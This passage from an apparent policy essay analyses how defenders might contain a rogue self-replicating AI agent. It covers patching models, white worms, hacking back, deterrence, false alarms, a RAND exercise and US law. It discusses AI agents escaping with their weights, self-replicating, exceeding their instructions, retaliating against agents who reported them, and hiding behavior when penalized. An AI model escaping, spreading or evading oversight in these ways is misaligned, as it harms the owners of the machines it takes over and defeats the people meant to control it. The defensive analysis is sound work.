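A standard model of epidemics gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. Let s be the share of machines that are vulnerable and i the share that a rogue agent has taken. Each copy of the agent would take b new machines a day if all the others were vulnerable, and owners patch a fraction m of the remaining vulnerable machines each day:

ds/dt = −b·s·i − m·s

di/dt = b·s·i

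Vulnerable machines disappear in two ways, because the agent takes some and owners patch others. Nobody wins back a machine that the agent has taken. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result shows that s + i + (m/b)·ln(i) stays constant. The spread ends when no vulnerable machines are left, so setting s to zero gives the final share taken:

i + (m/b)·ln(i/i0) = s0 + i0

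Here s0 and i0 are the starting shares. The rates matter only through their ratio, m/b, so halving the speed of the agent's spread helps as much as doubling the speed of patching.

Suppose that b is 1, so that each copy at first takes one new machine a day. The table shows the agent's final share of all machines. In the first two columns of results, the agent starts with one machine in a million and patching begins at once. In the last column, patching begins only when the agent has 1% of the machines.

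| Remaining vulnerable machines patched each day | m/b | Nothing patched beforehand | Half patched beforehand | Patching starts once 1% are taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 86% | 37% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 36% | 1.6% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2% | 0.015% | 59% |

The large differences come from exponential growth. As long as the agent has few machines, its final share is close to i0·e^(b·s0/m). Patching half the machines beforehand halves the exponent, which is about as effective as patching twice as fast once the agent appears. The middle row therefore falls from 36% to 1.6%, close to the 2% that defenders would lose if they patched 10% a day from the start. If they patch 10% a day but begin only when the agent has 1% of the machines, they still lose 59% of them.

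The model therefore strongly supports patching before a rogue agent exists. It supports occupying machines much less, even though an occupied machine would also disappear from s in the equations. A patch stays in place without further effort and leaves the owner full use of the computer, while digital vermin do neither. Vermeer would also release them only in an emergency, too late to benefit from starting early. Occupying machines in advance would score well in the model only because it leaves out what the owners would lose.

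The equations also treat every machine as equally useful and equally easy to reach, but few real machines can run a large AI model. They assume that owners can patch every machine, but many old devices will never get an update. If a tenth of the machines had no patch, the agent would eventually take all of that tenth, however fast owners patched the rest. A patched machine may also have a second vulnerability, and an agent that rents its computers does not need vulnerable ones.

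The most serious omission is a rogue agent's ability to adapt, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, point out that a worm can avoid detection by spreading less aggressively. The resulting lower b gives owners more time to patch, but the agent could also switch to a different hole when owners began closing the first one, or learn from a published patch where to attack.

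### How patches do in a race against worms

More detailed studies also find that speed matters, but differ on how fast patches can travel. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005), a Microsoft technical report, considers a network of dedicated servers that warn one another about a worm, filter its traffic and pass patches to nearby computers. As in the simple model, the number of computers eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate. The patching rate needed to keep infections below a given limit rises only slowly as the number of servers grows. Vojnovic and Ganesh thought automatic patching could work if something limited how fast infected machines scanned for new victims.

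The abstract of *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches*, a 2008 version of the same work, puts more emphasis on how hard it is to patch in time. Even "dumb" worms that choose addresses at random require very fast patching, and defenders lose time detecting the worm, making the patch and distributing it.

Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, compared two ways of delivering a patch against a worm like Code Red. In their comparison, 360,000 computers were vulnerable and each infected one could infect up to 1.8 others an hour. With a fixed number of patch servers, about 200,000 computers were infected within 7 hours, and clearing the worm took about 25 hours. When patched computers passed the patch on to others, and the patch could spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at around 1,000 and were gone in about 5 hours. The fixed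 servers did badly even when each could deliver patches 300 times as fast as one infected computer could infect others, because their total output stayed constant while the worm grew exponentially.

The mathematics would also cover a helpful worm, but the model's assumptions weaken the case for sending one out. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that every computer's owner subscribes to a patching service, so the patch can spread from machine to machine with consent. They also assume that few computers are infected when the patch comes out and that the patch can clean infected ones, but a rogue agent that has taken over a machine could block the patch.

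In *White worms don't work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers, then released an equally fast "white worm" to protect those not yet infected. The white worm saved less than 3% of the computers in the typical run when it was released after only 0.01% were infected, and it made almost no difference when they waited until 0.1% were infected.

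A short calculation gives nearly the same result. If two worms spread equally fast among the same vulnerable machines, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. At 0.01%, the malicious worm has 30 machines and the white worm has 1, so the white worm should end up with about 1 in 31, or 3%. If both start together, it should get half. Digital vermin would face this problem too, unless they started from many machines at once or spread much faster than the rogue AI. Weaver and Ellis doubt that speed would be a lasting advantage, because whoever writes a malicious worm can use the same tricks.

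To start early enough, defenders would have to release a white worm almost automatically at the first alarm. Weaver and Ellis report that the best worm detectors of the time raised a false alarm just over once a day. A false alarm wastes an hour if it only alerts system administrators, but it could cause a catastrophe if it releases a worm. As in Jervis's problem, the advantage of going first leaves no time to find out whether there is an enemy.

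A fast white worm can also do as much damage to a network as the worm it is fighting. Weaver and Ellis write that one released against Slammer, a 2003 worm that flooded networks with traffic, would have been equally disruptive while it spread. They recommend that owners install patching systems in advance. These systems can work faster than any worm because they already have a list of the machines to update and can send the patch to all of them at once.

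Even so, such systems would miss the abandoned router, and Weaver and Ellis are mostly thinking of company networks. A white worm could reach that router, but probably only before the malicious worm had patched the vulnerability it used to get in.

Defenders can also slow the spread. Chen, Gao and Ji found that existing defenses exploit three characteristics of a worm's spread: the number of vulnerable machines, how fast the worm scans for them and how long an infection takes. Patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines. A network operator can slow the scanning by limiting how quickly each computer opens new connections, without changing anything on the computers themselves. This limit would be less effective against an agent that chose its targets carefully and made few connections.

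### Do defenders have the better models?

AI companies have given selected defenders early access to their strongest models, and open-weight models trail those by some months. Some people conclude that defenders will have the better AI when they need it. *Digital Storm*, a blog post about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, agrees that defenders have a head start but expects similar capabilities to spread within months.

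A lead of months in model capability may not matter much on easy tasks, and a rogue agent does not need the best model to exploit old vulnerabilities in neglected machines. In Palisade's self-replication test, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model. Lohn points out that a better model may bring no benefit if a worse one is good enough for the task, and that a fast, cheap model may beat a smarter one in a race.

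The lead is therefore worth roughly as much as the patching owners complete during it. To halve the number of vulnerable machines, owners would have to patch about 11% of the remaining ones each month over a six-month lead, or about 21% each month over a three-month lead. If defenders spend the lead finding holes that nobody fixes, it does not reduce s.

Defenders' lead also depends on the rogue agent being an open-weight model. METR's assessment was about agents inside AI companies, and those agents may be running on models that the companies have not released. If one of them escaped with its weights, defenders would have no better model to use against it, and they might not trust another copy of the same model to stop it. Companies would still have more compute and more people, at least at first.

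Defenders who expect to lose their lead soon have as much reason to patch now as to use their strongest agents now. Patching leaves them better off after the lead ends, while a hunter agent that was the best available one year might be useless the next. Defenders may still want to use their agents before there is a rogue one to fight, because they expect to be weaker later. States have gone to war for similar reasons.

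### Does the law slow down only one side?

A common argument is that a rogue agent can ignore the law while defenders have to obey it. The agent can take over a server without asking, use stolen money and lie to people. A defender needs permission, may have to get a court order and can go to prison for a mistake.

This is true of breaking in but much less so of other measures. A company can legally patch its own servers, a cloud provider can close a suspicious account, and an owner can invite a hunter in. Defenders can also do many things openly that a hiding agent must do in secret, such as buying computers in bulk, hiring staff, asking the police for help and warning other companies. Lohn notes that defenders share what they learn about an attack, often automatically, so an agent that makes many attempts gives them more chances to find it. He also thinks governments might allow companies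 more offensive methods if defending against AI attacks became much harder without them.

Part of the delay that people blame on the law comes from defenders' own procedures. Lohn describes defenders waiting for approval to buy a tool, wipe a computer or shut down a program, while attackers mostly need no one's approval. Some of this caution is sensible. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many industries. But an organization can decide in advance who may approve what and give standing approval for routine steps.

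How much a delay matters depends on how fast the agent spreads. Growing from one machine in a million to 1% of machines takes about 13 doublings. If the agent doubled every hour, which is about how long Palisade's agents needed for each copy, it would reach 1% in just over half a day, and a court order that took a week would come far too late. If it doubled every three days, closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect for household devices, it would need about 40 days, long enough for a court to act. An agent that had to search for suitable machines would probably take longer than an hour to double, but nobody has measured this outside a test.

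Even in the fast case, lifting the legal restrictions would not make up for a late start. Defenders would still have to detect the agent, work out which machines it controlled and build something that could remove it, all while the agent kept growing. To save time, a government could agree beforehand with courts and network operators on who may act and on what evidence, without allowing anyone to enter private computers before a rogue agent was on them.

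## Do the arguments for and against hacking back apply to rogue AI?

Some companies that suffer cyberattacks would rather hack back than wait for the authorities. Hacking back means responding to a cyberattack by entering or disrupting the attacker's computers without permission. The idea came up again in 2026. Adam Marrè of the security company Arctic Wolf says in Defense One's *US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate* (2026) that it comes up every five to ten years and that the discussion breaks down every time, mainly over legal and ethical concerns. Sending a hunter/killer AI after a rogue agent would be a form of hacking back, but the debate is mostly about human criminals and foreign governments.

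At an event held by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, said an operation is offensive if it takes place on someone else's device, lacks the owner's permission and aims to cause disruption or damage. Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI meet all three conditions, even if their purpose is defensive. Patching a stranger's computer meets only the first two, though it may cause damage by accident.

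### The debate over US policy in 2026

In March, the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" to disrupt adversaries' networks. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) took this as a call for hacking back and described it as "an incredibly dumb idea". He accepts counterattacks in war, but in peacetime he considers them revenge, because they punish people whom no court has found guilty. A victim who hacks back may also hit the wrong target. A computer that seems to be attacking may be a "zombie" under someone else's control, which makes its owner a victim too. Schneier also opposes an online version of letters of marque, which governments once issued to license private ships to attack enemy vessels.

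CyberScoop reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. In August, however, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies attack foreign criminal groups' systems under government direction. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not settled how it would pay or protect the companies.

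Emily Otto, a former US Cyber Command officer, supports the program in an article for the think tank CEPA. She argues that the government is overwhelmed and needs companies' staff and technical access. The FBI receives about 3,000 cybercrime complaints a day, and reported losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the think tank CSIS, also broadly supports the program. It argues that companies could add speed and scale and help deter attackers, but recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency.

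Much of the industry is less keen. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* commits members to a "no offense" principle and rejects private hacking back, citing mistaken targets, harm to bystanders and escalation. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* quotes Drew Bagley of the security firm CrowdStrike, who warns of "so many unintended consequences" if companies could hack back freely. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at large companies to stay away while the legal and operational risks remain so poorly defined.

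### Can anyone deter an AI agent?

Hacking back might stop attacks through punishment or denial. Punishment works if the attacker decides that another attack isn't worth the trouble. Denial takes away something the attacker needs, such as a server, so it can work even if the attacker still wants to attack.

At an event held by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued for punishing attackers. He thinks purely passive defense has emboldened adversaries, and that destructive attacks on American industrial systems are fairly rare because foreign states fear retaliation. His argument relies on those states having digital infrastructure of their own to lose. A rogue agent has no power grid to retaliate against, and police cannot imprison it.

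Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, expects arrest and prosecution to have little effect on AI agents, writing, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Rohlf is right that fear of punishment won't deter them, but overstates how little defenders can take from them. A rogue agent needs compute, and it loses some each time a defender removes a copy. This is denial, which works even if the agent doesn't care about the loss.

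*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison would not obviously deter them. Developers could try to teach agents to value these things so that punishment would deter them, but this might backfire. An agent that wanted its own money could come into conflict with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

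There is a little experimental evidence. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town in which AI agents running on the Grok model could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In some runs, other agents could report a crime and have the offender punished. In others, the software blocked crimes before they took effect. Punishment made no visible difference to the offenders. In one of the studies, the median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders targeted the agents who had reported them. Blocking stopped all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs.

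The comparison favoured the software, which was bound to succeed because every action had to pass through it and the agents had no means of attacking it. The internet has no such checkpoint. The researchers also designed the protocol that did the blocking. A single agent, whose instructions pushed it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 punishments in that study, so the result may mostly reflect that agent's behaviour. When reports came with reliable proof, there were fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs of runs, which suggests that certainty of detection may have restrained some of the other agents.

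*Deviant Machines* (2026) reviews real AI incidents and finds none in which an agent anticipated a penalty and held back, as deterrence theory requires. This casts doubt on a proposal by Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) to use deterrence-style measures against harm by autonomous AI. If developers can penalize a model only in training, the model may learn to hide the behavior rather than stop it. A rogue agent that did understand the threat of deletion might likewise make its copies harder to find.

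Deterrence still works on people, because someone who releases an AI worm can go to prison and a careless company can lose a lawsuit. But punishing them after the release does not stop the agent. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, warn that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", which leaves a gap in defense plans built around human enemies. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC makes a similar point about some present-day attackers and recommends reducing the share of attacks that succeed, which patching does without any hacking back.

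### Slow police and private skill

Supporters have a stronger argument about delay. A scam that runs for another month does another month's harm, but a self-replicating agent may have many times as many copies by then. However, Nick Leiserson said at a webinar that private companies might disrupt government operations against the same targets, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A process for preventing such clashes takes up the time that letting companies act was supposed to save.

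Clashes would be worse between hunter/killer AIs. One company's hunter would look like a rogue agent to another company's hunter, because both are unfamiliar AI programs that have broken into a computer and are trying to stay there. Unless the hunters could recognize one another in a way that a rogue agent could not fake, they might attack each other on a third party's server.

People in the industry disagree about whether companies are better at this work than the government. Kevin Spease, who runs ISSE Services, told Defense One that companies have "far better expertise." Ryan Anschutz of IBM, formerly of the FBI, said that some federal agencies are far ahead of the private sector in offensive hacking. At the webinar, Jason Kikta called it "farcical" to suppose that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency.

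The companies' claim is stronger for a rogue AI, because the people who best understand advanced models mostly work for the companies that make them. They could study a captured copy or explain how the model tends to behave, and neither requires permission to break into anything. A company whose model had escaped would know the most about it, but might also want to conceal how far it had spread.

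Otto responds to fears of reckless companies by saying that the government would vet them and approve their operations. This safeguard is weaker if the companies use AI agents. As Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, an agent that bypassed its limits would by definition be operating outside government supervision.

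Companies also worry that the attacker will retaliate. CSIS mentions fears that drug cartels would take revenge on employees. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) reports that when the FBI and its partners acted against Flax Typhoon, a hacking group based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realized they were attacking the FBI. A private company would not have had that protection, and a rogue agent might not stop even for the FBI.

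### Every occupied machine belongs to someone else

Human attackers already hide by sending their traffic through hijacked routers, company servers and cloud accounts. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a strike against one cloud virtual machine may affect other customers on the same hardware. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, considers harm to such bystanders perhaps the most significant risk of hacking back. Still, a defender who traces the attack far enough may reach a computer that the attacker owns.

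A rogue agent has to run on someone else's computer. If it rents one, the cloud company can switch the machine off without hacking it. Hacking back would therefore matter mainly for hijacked machines, whose owners are victims, though some may have neglected an update. Defenders would be attacking these victims' computers even if they targeted exactly the right machines.

Schneier's objection about vigilantes applies differently to a rogue AI. An AI agent has no right to a trial, and defenders would be trying to stop it rather than punish it, so it matters less that no court has found it guilty. But the owner of the machine it runs on does have rights, and a defender who wipes the disk destroys that person's property without a hearing. The owner might also have a good reason to want the defender to wait an hour, such as moving hospital records off the machine.

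One argument for hacking back is that an owner whose server hosts a rogue agent is harming other people, even if unintentionally, and has already lost control of the machine. Most people would accept a firefighter breaking down a door to stop a fire from spreading. But a firefighter can usually see the smoke, while a defender would often be relying on a detector, which could be wrong.

### Most alarms could be false

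Even experts often misidentify attackers. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's cybercrime intelligence team for almost four years, as saying that few organizations can reliably work out who committed an online crime. Finding a rogue agent is a somewhat different problem, because the defender has to pick out a few occupied machines among millions of clean ones. Even if a detector has a low error rate, most of the machines it flags can be clean.

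Suppose defenders check 10 million machines, of which 1,000 host a rogue agent. Their detector catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

- Correct alarms: 99% of 1,000 = 990
- False alarms: 0.1% of 9,999,000 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are correct: 990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false because clean machines far outnumber the rest. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean machine in 10,000.

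How much this matters depends on how defenders respond to an alarm. The harm figures below are illustrative guesses, based on the assumptions that a notice takes half an hour of the owner's time, one patch in a hundred breaks something, and a forced shutdown takes a machine offline for a day.

| Response to each alarm | Cost of the 9,999 false alarms | Result on the 990 occupied machines |
|---|---|---|
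| Send the owner a notice | About 5,000 hours of owners' time | The owner may remove the agent, if the notice gets read |
| Install a patch | About 100 machines with something broken | Closes the hole but leaves the agent in place |
| Force a shutdown | About 10,000 days of lost service | Stops the copy, but the owner also loses the machine for a day |

If acting on a correct alarm prevents harm worth B and acting on a false one causes harm worth C, then acting on every alarm does more good than harm only when 990 × B is greater than 9,999 × C, which means B must be at least about ten times C. A notice easily meets this condition because C is so small. A patch may meet it too, since closing a hole on a clean machine is useful in itself. A shutdown is much harder to justify, and using an average for C obscures the worst cases, since most of the 9,999 machines might be idle web servers but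 one could be running a hospital's intensive care unit.

Alarms are least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when removing a copy does the most good. If the agent had instead spread to 100,000 of the 10 million machines, the same detector would give 99,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 91% would be correct. The detector would also miss 10 of the original 1,000 copies. If defenders removed all the others but left the vulnerable machines unpatched, those 10 would need only about seven doublings to reach 1,000 again.

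A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, leaving about 980 correct alarms and only 10 false ones. But the mistakes would probably be related. For example, both checks might flag a student's open-weight model running on a university server as a rogue agent. The police clean-ups mostly avoided this problem because they targeted known malware, which is easier to recognize than an agent that changes its own code.

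### Why identifying the attacker comes first

The debate about escalation also changes, because a rogue agent is not a government. Otto considers the fear of escalation "overwrought", since states already attack one another's computers constantly without going to war, and the US program is aimed at criminals. Coker also quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who warns that an operation might damage systems linked to a state. According to the law firm Steptoe, foreign governments could treat the program itself as an escalation and retaliate against American companies, including ones that take no part in it.

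A hunter that followed a rogue agent abroad could provoke retaliation for the same reason. Chinese officials who found an American hunter on a government server might never have seen the agent it was chasing. They would also have little time to investigate. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord points out that AI speeds up attacks, which leaves less time for human judgment and diplomacy. The rogue agent might benefit from framing a government, because states that blame one another are less likely to cooperate against it.

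RAND's exercise shows how this uncertainty affects a response. Smith and colleagues ran it four times with different groups over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the heads of US security departments and agencies and had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In one session, all 11 participants came from government.

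In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

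All four groups spent much of the first half discussing who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to keep China from moving against Taiwan. Against terrorists, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

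Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Most involve systems that the defenders own or whose operators they can call. Officials could take these measures without waiting a week to learn who was responsible.

Once participants knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for better ways to shut down particular systems, the ability to capture and study copies of the AI, and rules of engagement. Every group also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Such a channel would make a hunter program less dangerous, because the United States could explain the program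 before China found it.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials might ask for under pressure, but it did not test whether a counterattack would work. The organizers also told participants in the second half that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials might have to act without being sure. Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them respond more aggressively, so a false alarm could do the most harm when officials were least willing to wait.

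Two of the groups discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy potentially dangerous robots and other machines, but neither reached agreement. Some participants thought the emergency might justify it. Others replied that such vigilantism could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

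## What does the law allow on computers the defender does not own?

A company may do nearly anything to its own computers to keep a rogue agent out, but very little to someone else's without permission. This is true in the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, and good intentions are rarely an exception. Governments can do more, usually with approval from a judge or an independent body. To act on computers abroad, they need the other country's consent or one of a few narrow justifications. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules for human criminals and hostile states, and some are a poor fit for an agent that nobody controls.

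### The US ban on unauthorized access

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the act prohibits seven kinds of conduct, including obtaining information by entering a computer without authorization and knowingly causing damage by sending a program or command. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

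Patching a stranger's server would probably break the ban on obtaining information, because the program has to read something, such as the version of the installed software, before it can fix anything. For a first offense, the maximum penalty is one year in prison in the simplest case and five years if the intruder acted for financial gain, as a security firm with paying clients might. The patch would less clearly count as damage, which the act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The firm could argue that the patch made the server sounder, and the owner could reply that the billing software had stopped working. Someone who released digital vermin could not make the firm's argument, because the vermin are meant to reduce a computer's available capacity.

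Household devices with no password are a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, and a defender might argue that the gate is up on a TV box anyone can log in to. That argument supports looking around the device better than it supports installing software on it, and it doesn't apply to a defender who gets in through a security hole.

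Owners can also sue. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, explains that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA may claim compensation. In most cases the loss has to reach $5,000 within a year, but the cost of investigating counts towards it. An owner who found an unknown program on a server and called in a consultant could easily spend that much.

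Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, even when the statute would allow it. Its definition of such research includes correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy might protect someone who carefully fixed one server, but it would be a weak basis for sending agents to fix thousands, because the department can change it and the servers' owners can sue regardless.

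An AI agent is not a legal person, so the defendant would be whoever sent it. The offenses in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015) depend on what that person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a firm tells its agent to patch only customers' machines and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to finish the job, prosecutors would struggle to convict the firm because it did not intend the intrusion. The supplier might still sue for negligence under state law. A firm that told its agent to secure every vulnerable server it could find could not claim that the intrusions were unintended.

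The CFAA makes an exception for lawfully authorized "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. "Protective" activity could include stopping an agent even if there was no culprit to catch. But the agency would still need a warrant or some other legal power, because the exception covers only activity that is already lawfully authorized.

### What counts as a defensive measure

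The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to operate "defensive measures", which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as almost anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that destroy someone else's system, make it unusable, substantially harm it or provide unauthorized access to it. The exclusion does not apply if the owner has properly consented, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security*.

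A patch therefore counts as a defensive measure if the owner has agreed to it, but not if it was installed by breaking in, however well it works. The statute also requires a company to protect the measure against unauthorized access, according to the text published by GovInfo. Wifatch had back doors, so it might have had trouble meeting that requirement even if every router's owner had agreed to it.

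The act is in force but may soon expire. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions (Hunton, *Congress extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*). The latest moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

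If the act lapsed, breaking into computers would still be illegal, because the CFAA bans it. The lapse would instead hurt companies that work with consent. For example, a cloud provider that found traces of a rogue agent might have its lawyers review the evidence before warning a competitor.

### A failed bill and a warrant rule

Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema tried to loosen the ban in 2017 with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, and Graves tried again in 2019, but neither version became law. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defense against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the intrusion or monitor the attacker. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and the computer's owner could still have sued them.

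The bill would have done little for someone fighting a rogue agent. A firm could not have used it to patch a server in advance, because it applied only to victims and only after an intrusion. It also restricted what victims could do on an "intermediary" computer, one that an attacker had used but did not own or primarily control. Most machines that a rogue agent hijacked would start out in this category. If the agent locked the owner out completely, a lawyer might argue that the agent had primary control. The computer would then no longer count as an intermediary, and its owner would lose the bill's protection just when the defender most wanted to wipe the disk.

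Police have a more practical tool in Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before December 2016, a judge could usually approve searches only within one federal district, which was awkward for a botnet spread across the whole country. An amendment now lets one judge approve remote searches and seizures in two situations:

- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is.
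- Officers are investigating damage that breaks the CFAA, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

The Justice Department relied on warrants like these for remote clean-ups, treating the malware as something the FBI could seize and delete. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, though they may do so after the operation.

The rule for botnets covers only computers that an intruder has already damaged. It would not let the FBI patch healthy servers before a rogue agent reached them, however likely that was. It also requires a criminal investigation, which would be easy to justify in the first days of an outbreak, when a person might have released the agent. If investigators found that no one had, they might no longer have a suspected crime to investigate, even though the agent was still spreading. A judge might accept that someone's recklessness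 was still under investigation, but Congress could remove the doubt by allowing warrants for dangerous software whether or not anyone is to blame.

An American warrant also has no automatic force abroad. If the computer whose location was concealed turns out to be in Brazil, the judge's approval does not make the search lawful there.

### Companies that hack for the government

Another route is President Trump's memorandum of August 12, 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which lets vetted American companies spy on and attack foreign criminal groups' computers. The National Coordination Center runs the program under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

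The law firm alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) emphasizes that the memorandum does not let companies hack back on their own. Cooper and Chertoff think the program resembles defense contracting more than unrestricted hacking back. A company must show technical skill, past performance, secure facilities and reliable staff, and sign a contract with one of the two departments. It may also sign commercial agreements with other businesses, use their information about a threat, and propose an operation. An AI company whose model had escaped could therefore hire a participating firm and share what it knew, but could not authorize the firm to break into other people's computers.

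The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. This rule would be hard to apply to a hunter/killer AI that chose its own route, since nobody could know beforehand whether it would reach a hospital. An approval that listed particular machines would be clearer, but the list might be out of date by the time both departments agreed on it.

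The company must stop if it discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States or one abroad that an American controls. It must then limit the intrusion's effects and notify the center at once. This duty is a serious obstacle for programs that copy themselves, because they would need an off switch, which Vermeer treats as optional, and it would have to reach every copy.

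The memorandum also allows the departments to require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Hunton's *White House memorandum establishes framework for government directored private sector cyber operations* correctly reports that the departments can choose whether to require the bond, but Cooley describes it as compulsory.

The $1 million bond is also small for the scale of an AI outbreak. If a hunter wrongly shut down 10,000 machines for a day, the bond would come to $100 per machine, and nothing in the memorandum directs the money to the owners. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that AI agents make it more likely that an operation will exceed its limits, which could cost a company its bond or expose it to lawsuits "at machine speed".

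Government approval may not protect the company from those lawsuits. The memorandum describes the operations as part of federal law enforcement's investigative, protective or intelligence work, which closely follows the wording of the CFAA's exception. Alston & Bird, another law firm, thinks the White House meant to bring companies under that exception. Cooley doubts that the exception clearly covers a private company acting for the government, so a company might have to argue the point in court if sued. According to Mondaq's *Trump administration signals greater private role in offensive cyber operations*, which predates the memorandum, state law adds claims such as trespass and negligence, and federal budget law generally stops agencies from promising to cover a contractor's losses without limit.

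Companies would face more legal risk abroad. The memorandum requires the program to respect the United States' international obligations, but it does not mention foreign criminal law. Cooley says that most countries have their own hacking laws and that an American contract gives no immunity from them. An engineer who took part in an approved operation against a server in France could be arrested on a later trip there. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* also warns that companies may hit foreign businesses by mistake. It describes a safer precedent from January 2026, when Google used a court order to take down a network of hijacked devices that criminals rented to hide their traffic.

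The program was still being set up in the autumn. CSIS had observed in August that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". The directors had until October 11 to set operating procedures. On October 15, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was still moving to fill the program's leadership positions. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027.

Congress has considered a similar change for the military. Contractors may currently supply hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel may use them against an adversary, according to IST's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added a pilot program for contractor cyber operations to its annual defense bill (Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026)).

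### Would a rogue agent count as a target?

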